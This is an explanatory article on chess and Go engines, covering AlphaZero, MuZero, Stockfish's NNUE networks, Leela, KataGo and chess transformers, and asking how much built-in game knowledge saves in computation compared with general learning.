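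The new paper also reports that AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero also won matches that began from common human openings and from the positions used in the 2016 championship.

The objection that AlphaZero had better hardware than Stockfish is hard to settle, because the two programs need different kinds. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and cannot use TPUs, while AlphaZero's network would be very slow without them. DeepMind (2018) compares a first-generation TPU to a Titan V, a commercial graphics card, so a well-funded hobbyist could have bought hardware similar to AlphaZero's four chips. Better evidence comes from a handicap match, which AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The hardware was still unequal, but the result shows that AlphaZero could have won with somewhat less speed.

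DeepMind ran all of these matches itself and, by ChessBase's count, published only 210 of the 1,000 main games.

AlphaZero's results in shogi were more lopsided. It beat elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws in the first match, and won 91 per cent of the games in the second. With a hundredth of elmo's thinking time, it still won 46 per cent. In the 2018 Go match, it won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero after 13 days of training, compared with 34 hours in the earlier run.

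### Fewer positions, more computation on each

In the 2017 chess match, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. The 2018 paper gives 60,000 and 60 million. ChessBase explains that the earlier figures came from the starting position alone, while the later ones are averages over whole games. Deep Blue had searched 126 million positions a second, about 1,600 times AlphaZero's 2017 figure.

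AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than Stockfish but spent more computation on each, so these figures do not mean that it used less computation overall. It ran each position through a network of 20 residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers, whereas Stockfish added up a list of weighted features. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network made up for the lower speed by directing the search to the most promising lines.

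AlphaZero's developers also suggested why Monte Carlo tree search might suit a neural network better than alpha-beta search. A network's evaluations contain occasional large errors. Alpha-beta search uses minimax, which selects the highest or lowest score at every level, so one badly overrated position can determine the move chosen. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out. This was a conjecture, since they did not test AlphaZero's network inside an alpha-beta search. Until then, alpha-beta programs that used neural networks had been unable to compete with those that used faster, handcrafted evaluation functions.

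AlphaZero also did without Stockfish's other aids, including its opening book, endgame tables and many rules for cutting off unpromising lines. According to the preprint, some of these techniques would probably have made AlphaZero stronger, but DeepMind left them out to test learning from self-play alone. The result therefore shows that a program can beat the best hand-built engine without such aids, but leaves open whether the strongest possible program would use them.

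### What people still supplied

The preprint lists the knowledge that AlphaZero received:

- the complete rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it;
- an input and an output laid out in the shape of the board;
- an encoding of special rules and of the ways pieces move;
- the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of exploration noise;
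- a maximum game length, after which a chess or shogi game counted as a draw.

In chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. Each position takes 14 grids, of which twelve mark where each player's pieces of each type stand and two record whether the position has occurred before. The program receives these grids for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. The other seven hold the player's colour, the move count, the four castling rights and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which is included because the game is a draw when that number reaches 50.

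The output is also a stack of grids, 73 in all. The square identifies which piece to move, and the grid identifies how to move it. Fifty-six grids cover straight-line moves of up to seven squares in each of eight directions. Eight cover the knight's jumps, and nine cover moves where a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes something other than a queen. This gives 4,672 possible outputs, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

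This encoding seems to have been a convenience. When DeepMind replaced it with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, the final strength was almost identical and training was only slightly slower.

The network's convolutional layers are harder to classify. They apply the same three-by-three filter at every point of the board. That suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and depend on whether neighbouring points are empty. It suits chess less well, since a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn's options depend on which row it stands on. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish at chess with the same architecture it used for Go, so a close fit between network and game was not necessary for superhuman play, though a better-suited network might have needed less training. Later researchers tried transformers for chess.

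### Why the rules are worth so much

AlphaZero was given the rules of chess. They fit on a few pages, but a program that contains them can simulate the game perfectly, which gave AlphaZero two large advantages.

First, AlphaZero could look ahead without error. When the search considers a line 20 moves long, the position at the end is exactly the one those moves would produce. If the program had to guess the effect of each move, mistakes could build up along the line until the final evaluation was useless. Second, the simulator supplied as many training games as DeepMind's computers could play, each with a correct result. Few problems outside games offer this, and protein structure prediction does not.

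MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, shows which of these advantages a program can learn to replace. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the rules from the search and substituted three learned functions:

s_0 = h(observations)

(r, s_k) = g(s_(k−1), a_k)

(p, v) = f(s_k)

The first function, h, turns the recent board positions into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no fixed meaning. The second, g, takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward r. The third, f, produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero searches by applying g repeatedly, so within the tree it never works out an actual chess position, and it has no list of legal moves and no signal that a game has ended.

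DeepMind trained the three functions together on five-move sequences from recorded games, reducing the errors in the predicted probabilities, values and rewards. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions, so it need not describe the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, despite using 16 residual blocks per evaluation to AlphaZero's 20. In Go, its learned model also matched the perfect simulator in searches of up to 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times the search time used in training.

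Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari games, where it set a new record for average scores. But searching longer helped only a little, less than it did in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. They think the learned model was probably less accurate in the Atari games than in Go.

Schrittwieser and colleagues' description of MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules" is true only of its search beyond the current position. At that position, MuZero still receives the list of legal moves. During self-play, a program containing the real rules carries out each move and determines the winner. MuZero therefore learned to plan without this simulator, but still needed it to generate training games.

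It needed a lot of that experience. The main Atari version trained on 20 billion frames for each game, more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A second version reused old games by searching them again with the latest network, and trained on only 200 million frames, a little over five weeks of play. Its median score was 731 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 2,041 per cent for the main version.

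## Why does the strongest chess engine still contain hand-designed parts?

Stockfish, the chess program that lost to AlphaZero in 2017 and 2018, has won every season of the leading engine championship since mid-2020. Its volunteer developers have replaced its hand-written evaluation function with a neural network, but they still choose the network's inputs and write the rules that guide the search, largely for speed. Stockfish's alpha-beta search scores millions of positions a second on ordinary processors, and a network small enough to keep up has little capacity to compute on its own which pieces attack which.

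### A network trained on the old rules

Until 2020 Stockfish scored positions much as Deep Blue had, by combining chess concepts that people had picked and weighted. Its developers tested each change on Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play the new version against the old one. On 6 August 2020 they added a second way of scoring positions, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Nasu had invented it for shogi in 2018, according to *Chess AI* (2021).

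Stockfish's announcement reports two tests of the network against the hand-written function. In 60,000 games at ten seconds a side, plus a tenth of a second per move, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63 per cent, equivalent to a lead of 93 rating points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, its lead was 89 rating points. The network took about twice as long to compute as the old function, so the new version won despite examining fewer positions.

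The first networks learned from the hand-written evaluation function they would replace. Contributors ran Stockfish's search with that function to a moderate depth on millions of positions, then trained the network to predict the resulting scores. The network could then immediately approximate scores that the old function produced only after several plies of search, so *Chess AI* calls it a "search depth multiplier." These networks still relied on human chess knowledge, but it now came from the training targets instead of the scoring code.

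### How one move updates the network

Each input in the original design is 1 if a particular statement about the position is true, such as "White's king is on e1 and a white pawn is on e2", and 0 if it is false. The king can stand on any of 64 squares, as can each of the ten other kinds of piece (five types in two colours), which makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. A second set of the same size refers to the other king, for a total of 81,920, according to the explainer *NNUE*.

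Describing every piece in relation to a king is a form of domain structure. It suits chess and shogi, where a pawn that shelters the king is worth more than the same pawn elsewhere, but it would make no sense in Go, which has no king.

Almost all the inputs are 0 at any moment, because a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer has 256 weights for each input and adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1, which gives 256 totals for each king, or 512 in all. The remaining layers reduce these to 32 numbers, then to another 32, and finally to a single score. Based on the layer sizes listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, the first layer has about 10.5 million weights and the later layers have about 17,400 in total. Nearly all the weights are therefore in the first layer, which the network seldom has to recompute.

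Suppose White opens the game by moving a pawn from e2 to e4. Of the 30 inputs that were 1 for White's king, 29 stay as they were. The engine only has to calculate

new totals = old totals − w(king e1, pawn e2) + w(king e1, pawn e4)

where each w is a list of 256 weights. Here are three of the 256 totals, with invented weights:

| | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 20 | 5 | −8 |
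| Subtract: pawn on e2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Add: pawn on e4 | 7 | 1 | −3 |
| **After the move** | **23** | **8** | **−12** |

The engine then updates the totals for Black's king in the same way. The two updates take 1,024 additions and subtractions, while adding up all the pieces again would take 15,360. A capture takes slightly more work because the engine must also subtract the captured piece's weights. A king move takes much more work because every input in that king's set includes its square, so the engine must add up the whole set again. After any move, the small later layers run in full.

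This arrangement suits alpha-beta search, which goes through positions one after another, most of them a single move away from one it has just scored. Ordinary processors handle such short, consecutive calculations well. Graphics cards can do far more arithmetic, but they need large batches of positions to work efficiently. AlphaZero's network would gain little from incremental updates, because each of its 40 or so convolutional layers spreads the effect of a changed square to neighboring squares, until most of the board is affected. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) calls NNUE "the best of both worlds" because it combines alpha-beta search with a neural network on a standard personal computer.

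### Removing the hand-written evaluation

The developers kept the old function for three years after adding the network, but stopped improving it. By 2023 Stockfish used it only in positions nearly decided by a large difference in material, where a fast, rough score was good enough. They deleted it that July. The old function took up roughly a quarter of the engine's code and was worth roughly 2 rating points, according to their note, reproduced in *Remove classical evaluation* on Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the engine without it rated 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 points lower.

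Those 2 points measure what the function still added to an engine that already had a network, not how good it was on its own. The developers thought it was probably the best evaluation function of its kind. They had kept the code partly because they hoped to find new inputs for the network or new ideas for the search in it, but they had found none. Deleting it made the engine slightly weaker but much simpler.

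Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first official release without the hand-written function. It added a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions quickly, which was the last task the old function was used for. Version 19, released in September 2026, removed the small network because it scored some positions badly, so the main network now does all the scoring.

This sequence matches Sutton's account well. People had spent years refining the hand-written function, and it worked well until a learned one overtook it. Within three years, the hand-written function had almost no value left.

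### Telling the network about attacks and pawns

People choose the inputs to NNUE networks, and Lombardo's thesis, *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (2024), compares different sets of them. Its claim that these networks have displaced the old evaluation functions "without the need of human knowledge" is true of the weights, but not of the choice of inputs. In November 2025, Stockfish's developers added a new kind, threat inputs, which encode which pieces attack which.

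The original inputs convey attacks only indirectly. When a white knight on e5 attacks a black rook on f7, one input records the knight and another the rook, and the first layer adds their weights. The knight contributes the same amount to the totals whether or not the rook is there, so only the small later layers can take account of the attack. The threat input for this attack is 1 when that knight and rook are on those squares. According to the developers' simplified description, threat inputs cover any pair in which one piece attacks the other's square, which would include a piece guarding another of its own side. People chose to include attacks as inputs, and training sets the weights for each one.

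The new inputs also make each update slower. When a pawn moves off a diagonal, for example, a bishop behind it may now attack several pieces, and the engine has to add the weights for all of those pairs. The developers worked on the change for more than half a year and exchanged over 11,000 messages about it. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), the engines Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess had adopted versions of the idea.

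In April 2026 the developers added a narrower input for a pawn blocked by another pawn (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, 2026). The table shows the gain from each change. The developers calculated the figure for ARM processors, the type used in phones and recent Apple computers. The other figures are calculated from the wins, draws and losses they reported, with approximate 95 per cent confidence margins.

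| Change | Test | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat inputs | Short games | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| Threat inputs | Long games | 3.8 ± 2.0 |
| Threat inputs | Very long games | 7.0 ± 2.7 |
| Threat inputs | Long games on ARM processors | 13.9 ± 1.9 |
| Blocked pawns | Short games | 2.5 ± 1.6 |
| Blocked pawns | Long games | 1.4 ± 0.9 |

These gains may be slightly too high, because Fishtest stops a test as soon as the evidence for an improvement is strong enough, which favours lucky runs.

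The threat inputs seem to have helped more in longer games, although Sutton's argument might imply that such inputs would matter less as the engine gets more time to compute. This is probably because a slower but more accurate evaluation is less of a handicap when there is plenty of time. The tests don't show the effect of more computation in training, though, and a larger network trained for longer might learn to recognise attacks without these inputs. It would also be slower, and the developers would have to make up the lost time elsewhere.

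Both input changes added much less strength than a whole release. Stockfish 18, the first release with threat inputs, is up to 46 points stronger than version 17. That gain also includes the effects of a revised search, better use of modern processors and a new training procedure. The gains were measured under different test conditions, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but on most hardware the threat inputs probably account for only a small part of the improvement.

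Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. It added inputs for pairs of pawns, which the developers say made the engine stronger, though their announcement gives no separate figure for them. It also removed some threat inputs that were redundant. The developers evidently keep hand-designed inputs that improve results and delete those that don't, just as they deleted the old evaluation function.

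### Learning from Leela

Stockfish's network now learns mainly from Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), and no longer from hand-written scores. Volunteers built Leela as an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. It learned chess through self-play, and its large network normally runs on graphics cards.

Stockfish's developers use Leela's network to evaluate a huge collection of chess positions, then train Stockfish's much smaller network to give similar scores. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Leela's network is too slow for Stockfish to use during a game, but it only has to evaluate each position once, before training. During games, Stockfish runs only the small network.

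The developers trained the networks for version 18 on over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network to make the scores consistent. By comparison, AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion chess positions. A small network that has to be fast in play can evidently use far more training data than you would expect from its size.

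It is unclear how much of Stockfish's strength comes from Leela, because neither announcement gives the gain from Leela's data alone. Making such data sets has also depended partly on individual know-how. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes the available advice as vague, with no implementation details and no explanation of why the techniques worked. With version 18, the Stockfish project moved to automated recipes that others can reproduce.

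Stockfish therefore combines methods that Sutton's essay treats as rivals. Much of its chess judgement came from self-play, run with a network and hardware that Stockfish itself could not use. People designed how a position is encoded for Stockfish's own network, and they wrote the search that uses the network's scores.

### Search rules that people still write

Stockfish's version of alpha-beta search contains many rules about which lines deserve attention. Here are some examples:

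- **Null-move pruning.** The engine imagines giving its opponent a free move. If its position is still very good after that, it assumes the real position is good too and stops searching it. This works because having the move is nearly always an advantage in chess. It can fail in certain endgames, where a player would rather pass.
- **Late-move reductions.** The engine sorts the moves by how promising they look and searches those near the end of the list less deeply, unless one of them turns out better than expected.
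- **Pawn history.** The engine records how well moves have worked with a given arrangement of pawns, and uses these records to decide which moves to try first.
- **Correction history.** When the search keeps finding that the network's scores are too high or too low for a certain pattern, the engine adjusts later scores to compensate.

Stockfish's developers say that correction history and other refinements in version 18 helped the engine detect stalemates and evaluate fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break.

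Some hand-written adjustments apply to the network's output. In July 2023, the month developers removed the old evaluation function, a developer restored a rule that multiplied the network's score by a factor based on the number of pawns. A person decided that the pawn count should matter, though Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716* (2023) records that an automatic procedure tuned some of the numbers.

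People propose these rules and keep the ones that pass tests in actual games. Fishtest, which runs the tests, has played more than 10 billion games, using over 20,000 years of processor time. Improvements are often so small that detecting one takes tens of thousands of games. In December 2025, for example, a developer let the engine's parallel threads share their pawn history. The results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025) work out to a gain of about 6 points in the first test, which ran for 15,000 games. A later test of 47,000 short games gave a gain of about 2.3 points, and the developer concluded that the first result had probably been a fluke.

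This use of human knowledge differs from the one Sutton criticises. Deep Blue's engineers had to trust their judgement, or a grandmaster's, for most of their 8,000 features. Stockfish's developers can easily test an idea and discard it if it does not win games. They also benefit from cheaper computing, which lets them test more ideas and detect smaller gains.

### Stockfish, Leela and Reckless

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is the best-known contest between chess programs. Each season, the two leading engines in its Premier Division meet in a 100-game superfinal at long time limits. Leela won two of these matches, in 2019 and early 2020, when Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation, but has not won one since.

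| Season | Dates | Stockfish's opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | January–April 2020 | Leela | 47.5–52.5 |
| 18 | May–July 2020 | Leela | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | August–October 2020 | Leela | 54.5–45.5 |
| 25 | August–October 2023 | Leela | 52–48 |
| 26 | May–June 2024 | Leela | 57–43 |
| 27 | October 2024–January 2025 | Leela | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | June–September 2025 | Leela | 57.5–42.5 |
| 29 | January–April 2026 | Reckless | 59–41 |

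Stockfish regained the title from Leela in Season 18 with a version from June 2020, two months before it added its neural network, so the network did not end Leela's success. In the next season, with the network, Stockfish's score against Leela improved by only one point. The network version had led an older Stockfish by 90 rating points in fast games, but that lead did not carry over to slow games against Leela, a different kind of engine that was also improving.

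Stockfish won its 19th title, and its 12th in a row, in Season 29, according to Chessdom, which organises the championship. The runner-up was Reckless, an engine by Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors that was first submitted to TCEC in August 2024. It took Leela's usual place in the superfinal by scoring 34 points in the Premier Division to Leela's 31, while Stockfish scored 35 (Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*). Leela had nearly missed the previous superfinal, qualifying by a single point after beating its rival Integral in the last game of the division (Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*).

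Season 29 was the latest full season completed by early October 2026. In May 2026 Stockfish also won a TCEC final with shuffled starting positions, beating the engine Torch by 31.5 to 18.5.

The matches between Stockfish and Leela test hardware as well as software, because the two programs run on different hardware. In Season 17, the organisers gave Stockfish 88 processor cores and Leela four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. By Season 28 they had much more powerful machines, which Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* calls "levels above any other setup available publicly" without listing the parts. There is no agreed way to make such a contest equal. The organisers could match the hardware by price, electricity use or the amount of arithmetic it can do, and each choice might give a different score. Followers of the event argue about this, and in the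 forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Uski, 2026), one participant compared giving Leela so much graphics power to "tying a rocket to a horse".

Hardware can affect how much a single change improves an engine. In long-game tests, the threat inputs added about 4 points on Fishtest's usual mix of computers and about 14 on ARM processors. Leela trailed by about 50 points in Season 28, so hardware would need to have a larger effect than this to reverse that result, but a processor also differs much more from a set of graphics cards than from another kind of processor.

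Stockfish's win over Reckless does not have this problem, since both engines run on ordinary processors. A 59–41 score corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points, and the standard error of the match score is roughly 4 points, so Stockfish was very probably the better program. But the match provides little evidence about hand-built structure, because Reckless is also an alpha-beta engine with an NNUE network. One of its co-authors had also thought of something similar to the blocked-pawn inputs.

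Leela's absence from the superfinal also does not prove that it had become weaker than Reckless against Stockfish. Uski notes that Leela scored 50 per cent (4 points out of 8) against Stockfish in the Premier Division, while Reckless scored 3.5. Reckless qualified because it took 30.5 points from its 48 games against the other engines and Leela took only 27. Eight games are far too few to rank the two engines, and even the gap between their superfinal scores, 42.5 for Leela and 41 for Reckless, is too small to rank them.

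The championships show that fast search with a small network and hand-designed inputs can match or beat a much larger network trained by self-play, when each runs on hardware the organisers consider suitable for it. They don't show that the hand-designed parts are the reason. Even on matched hardware, a Stockfish win would be partly due to Leela's training method, because Stockfish's network learned from Leela's evaluations.

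## How much computation does built-in game knowledge save?

Game-specific design cuts the computation needed for a given playing strength by a factor of about 2.6 in Go and 1.6 in chess in tests that change little else. Larger factors, from 8 to 50, come from comparing whole systems that also differ in training data, software or the way they choose a move.

### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

Few researchers could afford to repeat AlphaZero's training. Facebook did so for Go with ELF OpenGo, using 2,000 V100 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 of the same processors, or 1.4 processor-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's total. KataGo started from random play and used no human games.

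Wu kept AlphaZero's basic method and made two kinds of changes. The first kind consists of four changes that would suit many games. First, KataGo varied the length of its searches. A game gives only one result, so a program learns to forecast results best from many quickly played games, but it needs long searches to find better moves. KataGo at first ran 600 simulations on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the others, and trained only on positions from the long searches. This averaged 225 simulations per turn, so KataGo could play over twice as many games as it could have with 600 on every turn. Second, it gave unusual moves a minimum number of simulations, then removed the unsuccessful ones from the training targets. Third, some layers of its network summarised the whole board and passed the summary to every point, because each convolution combines information only from nearby points.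 Fourth, the network learned to predict the opponent's reply as well as its own move.

The other changes apply only to Go. During training, KataGo's network also predicted the final score and which player would own each point. Its inputs marked groups of stones with few liberties (adjacent empty points), already safe areas, and stones that could be captured in a ladder, a long forced chase across the board. Two small rules about passing shortened the ends of games.

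To measure each change, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days with one component missing.

| Component removed | Type | Rating points lost | Saving from the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | General | 87 | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration and target pruning | General | 53 | 1.25× |
| Whole-board summaries | General | 176 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 74 | 1.30× |
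| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65× |
| Go inputs and passing rules | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55× |

KataGo needed the equivalent of about 1.6 billion evaluations by its full-size network to reach a rating of 1,168. Without its Go-specific inputs and passing rules, it needed 2.5 billion.

The four general savings multiply to about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a total of 9.1. Multiplying them assumes they are independent, and Wu did not train a version with all the Go-specific parts removed. This leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Wu attributes some of it to differences in infrastructure and implementation, and suspects that the short runs understated the benefits, since several were still growing when he stopped. On these figures, knowledge of Go accounts for about a quarter of the fiftyfold saving, measured on a logarithmic scale.

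The ownership predictions helped most. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership target does. Wu suggests, as a general rule, that when an outcome is made up of smaller outcomes, the network should be trained to predict those too. The rule could apply to many tasks, but someone who knows the task has to identify the smaller outcomes.

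### A chess transformer taught by Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a nearly standard transformer could play chess without search. The DeepMind team took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish over 24 years.

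The transformer reads a position as a string of 77 characters, followed by a possible move, and estimates the winning chances after that move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the best estimate. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

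In DeepMind's own tournament, the network rated about 300 points above AlphaZero's value network used in the same way. It rated 171 points below AlphaZero with a search of 400 simulations, and 412 below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its labels. Larger networks rated higher, from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million.

The program had two weaknesses that better training would not easily fix. It received almost no information about earlier moves, so it could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time and draw the game. It also rated all forced wins equally, so it could switch between a checkmate in three moves and another in five without ever finishing the game. DeepMind added a rule for repetitions and let Stockfish choose the move when the program's top five moves all looked winning. The grandmaster rating therefore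 includes some help from Stockfish during play.

Stockfish's larger contribution was the training data. The network had little domain structure, but its targets came from an engine with hand-designed inputs and search rules. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a strong program to learn from and is unlikely to do much better than it. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a similar 2025 project that also used Stockfish. These experiments show that a fairly generic network can learn much of what a specialised engine computes, but they don't show that it could have learned chess as well without the engine.

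### Giving a transformer the shape of the board

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero adapted the transformer to chess. According to their *Transformer Progress* (2024), the new network rated 270 points above their best convolutional one when both played without search, and it needed less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a related design, the Chessformer, which treats each of the 64 squares as one element of the input.

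A transformer's attention starts with a score for each pair of squares i and j:

e_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers calculated from what the network holds about each square. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to exp(e_ij). Square i receives a weighted average of information from all the squares.

This formula ignores where the squares are, so the designers have to add a position encoding. Monroe and Chalmers compared three kinds.

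An absolute encoding adds a learned list of numbers to each square before the attention step. The network then has to infer from the lists for c1 and g5 that the squares share a diagonal.

A relative bias adds a learned number to the score, chosen by the distance and direction from one square to the other:

e_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij

Suppose the network is updating c1 and considers only two other squares, g5 on the diagonal and c2 directly ahead. If both score 1, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the bias adds 2 for the step from c1 to g5, g5's score becomes 3 and its weight rises to 0.88. But the bias is the same whether c1 holds a bishop or a rook.

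The third encoding, which Shaw and colleagues developed for language models in 2018, adds learned lists for each pair of squares to both sides of the product:

e_ij = (q_i + a_ij) · (k_j + a'_ij) / √d

Multiplied out, the top of the fraction is

q_i · k_j + q_i · a'_ij + a_ij · k_j + a_ij · a'_ij

The last term works like the relative bias. The two middle terms combine the squares' positions with their contents, so a diagonal can matter more when a bishop stands on it. The full design also adds a learned vector to the information passed between squares.

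The designers divided the input into squares and gave the network a way to learn how each pair of squares is related, but none of these formulas contains the rule for how a bishop moves. Through training, most of the attention patterns in the largest Chessformer came to follow the moves of a particular piece. Choosing a generic tool to fit the task in this way is a mild form of domain structure.

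In tests, networks of about 6 million parameters matched the top move from Leela's search 57.4 per cent of the time with the absolute encoding, 58.2 per cent with the relative bias and 59.3 per cent with the third encoding. Switching from the absolute encoding to the third therefore added 1.9 percentage points, slightly more than the roughly 1.5 points gained by doubling the network at this size.

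### Where the savings of 8 and 30 times come from

Monroe and Chalmers also claim that their small Chessformer beats AlphaZero's network with 8 times less computation, and that their large one matches DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer with 30 times less. Both figures are for computing one move during play, without tree search.

| Network | How it chooses a move | Operations per move | Rating |
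|---|---|---|---|
| Small Chessformer | One evaluation | 0.214 billion | 2105 |
| AlphaZero | One evaluation | 1.77 billion | 1620 |
| Large Chessformer | One evaluation | 12.8 billion | 2347 |
| Large Chessformer | Evaluates every legal move | 256 billion | 2385 |
| DeepMind's transformer | Evaluates every legal move | 427 billion | 2299 |

Most of the thirtyfold saving comes from how the programs choose a move. DeepMind's program evaluates each legal move separately, which Monroe and Chalmers count as 20 evaluations, while the Chessformer can rank all the moves in one evaluation. When both programs evaluate every legal move, the saving falls to about 1.7-fold, although the Chessformer is 86 points stronger.

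Playing well from a single evaluation is still an advantage, but board geometry may not be the main reason for it. Ruoss and colleagues trained a version of their network to name the best move directly, and it was about 250 points weaker than the standard version trained on the same amount of data. They think this may be largely because it saw only the best move in each position, not how good the alternatives were. The Chessformer, by contrast, learned from the probabilities that Leela's search gave to all the moves.

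The eightfold comparison also combines differences in architecture and training data. AlphaZero's network was convolutional and learned from AlphaZero's own games, whereas the Chessformer is a transformer that learned from games by a recent Leela network of about 100 million parameters. The claimed savings leave out the computation used to generate those games. The large Chessformer's training set had 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each, and Leela searched about 600 positions for each move, which comes to some 60 trillion network evaluations.

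### A bias that changes with the position

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, use a position encoding that depends on the whole board. They call it Geometric Attention Bias, or GAB. It seems to be a development of "smolgen", a component that Leela's transformers already had in early 2024. In the small networks they trained to compare encodings, it works as follows:

1. The network reduces the contents of each square to 8 numbers, joins these into a list of 512, and compresses the list to 32 numbers that summarise the position.
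2. From this summary, it calculates 32 mixing weights for each attention head. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side.)
3. The network also has 32 learned templates, each a table with one number for every pair of squares. It multiplies each template by its mixing weight and adds the results together.
4. It adds the combined table to that head's attention scores.

In symbols, the bias for squares i and j is

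B_ij = m_1 T_1,ij + m_2 T_2,ij + … + m_32 T_32,ij

where each T is a template and each m is its mixing weight. Larger networks used more templates, up to 256. Because the weights depend on the position, a head can change its function during a game. One head in the large network followed many kinds of piece movement early in a game and mainly king moves near the end.

The researchers trained four small networks on the same data for the same number of steps.

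| Encoding | Parameters | Operations per evaluation | Relative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.7 million | 210 million | 0 ± 18 |
| Relative bias | 3.7 million | 210 million | 40 ± 18 |
| GAB | 4.0 million | 228 million | 83 ± 18 |
| GAB, smaller network | 2.5 million | 131 million | −4 ± 18 |

The absolute encoding needed 1.6 times as much computation to match the smaller GAB network. This saving applies to training as well as play, since all four networks trained on the same number of positions. It was almost the same for networks trained to predict human players' moves. These are the fairest chess comparisons available, but they do not include the 2024 paper's encoding, so we cannot tell from them whether GAB is better than that encoding.

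Monroe and colleagues also tested GAB in the full Leela engine, as part of a much larger network with 191 million parameters. On the same hardware, this version was 105 to 112 rating points stronger than Leela with a convolutional network of similar size. The gain comes from the whole redesign, including the switch to a transformer, so GAB's share is unknown. Leela has won three shorter TCEC events with Chessformer networks, beating Stockfish in the final of one.

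### Does the saving last as systems grow?

None of these experiments measured the saving at several scales. Wu's ownership targets were still helping at the end of his two-day runs, when KataGo was about as strong as a human professional. The GAB tests used networks of 5 million parameters or fewer, and the large network in Leela was not compared with an otherwise identical network that used a simpler encoding. Its lead over the convolutional version stayed almost the same when both had four times as much search time, but that tests the effect of more search, not of a larger network or more training.

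KataGo shows that a system with Go-specific parts can still benefit from more computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks trained for over 15,000 processor-days, about 29 times as many as the first run, and became stronger.

Suppose that playing strength R rises steadily with each doubling of computation C:

R = a + b log₂ C

If built-in knowledge makes computation go k times as far, the formula becomes

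R = a + b log₂(kC) = a + b log₂ C + b log₂ k

If each doubling of computation adds b points, and a system without built-in game knowledge needs k times as much computation to match the structured system, the structured system leads by b log₂ k points at every budget. For example, if b is 100 and k is 2.6, the lead is about 138 points.

A constant saving like this fits Sutton's view that growing computation matters most in the long run. If the price of computing halves every two years, falling prices would match a 2.6-fold saving in less than three years and a 1.6-fold saving in about 16 months. After twenty years, the same budget would buy about 1,000 times as much computation, far more than any of these designs saves.

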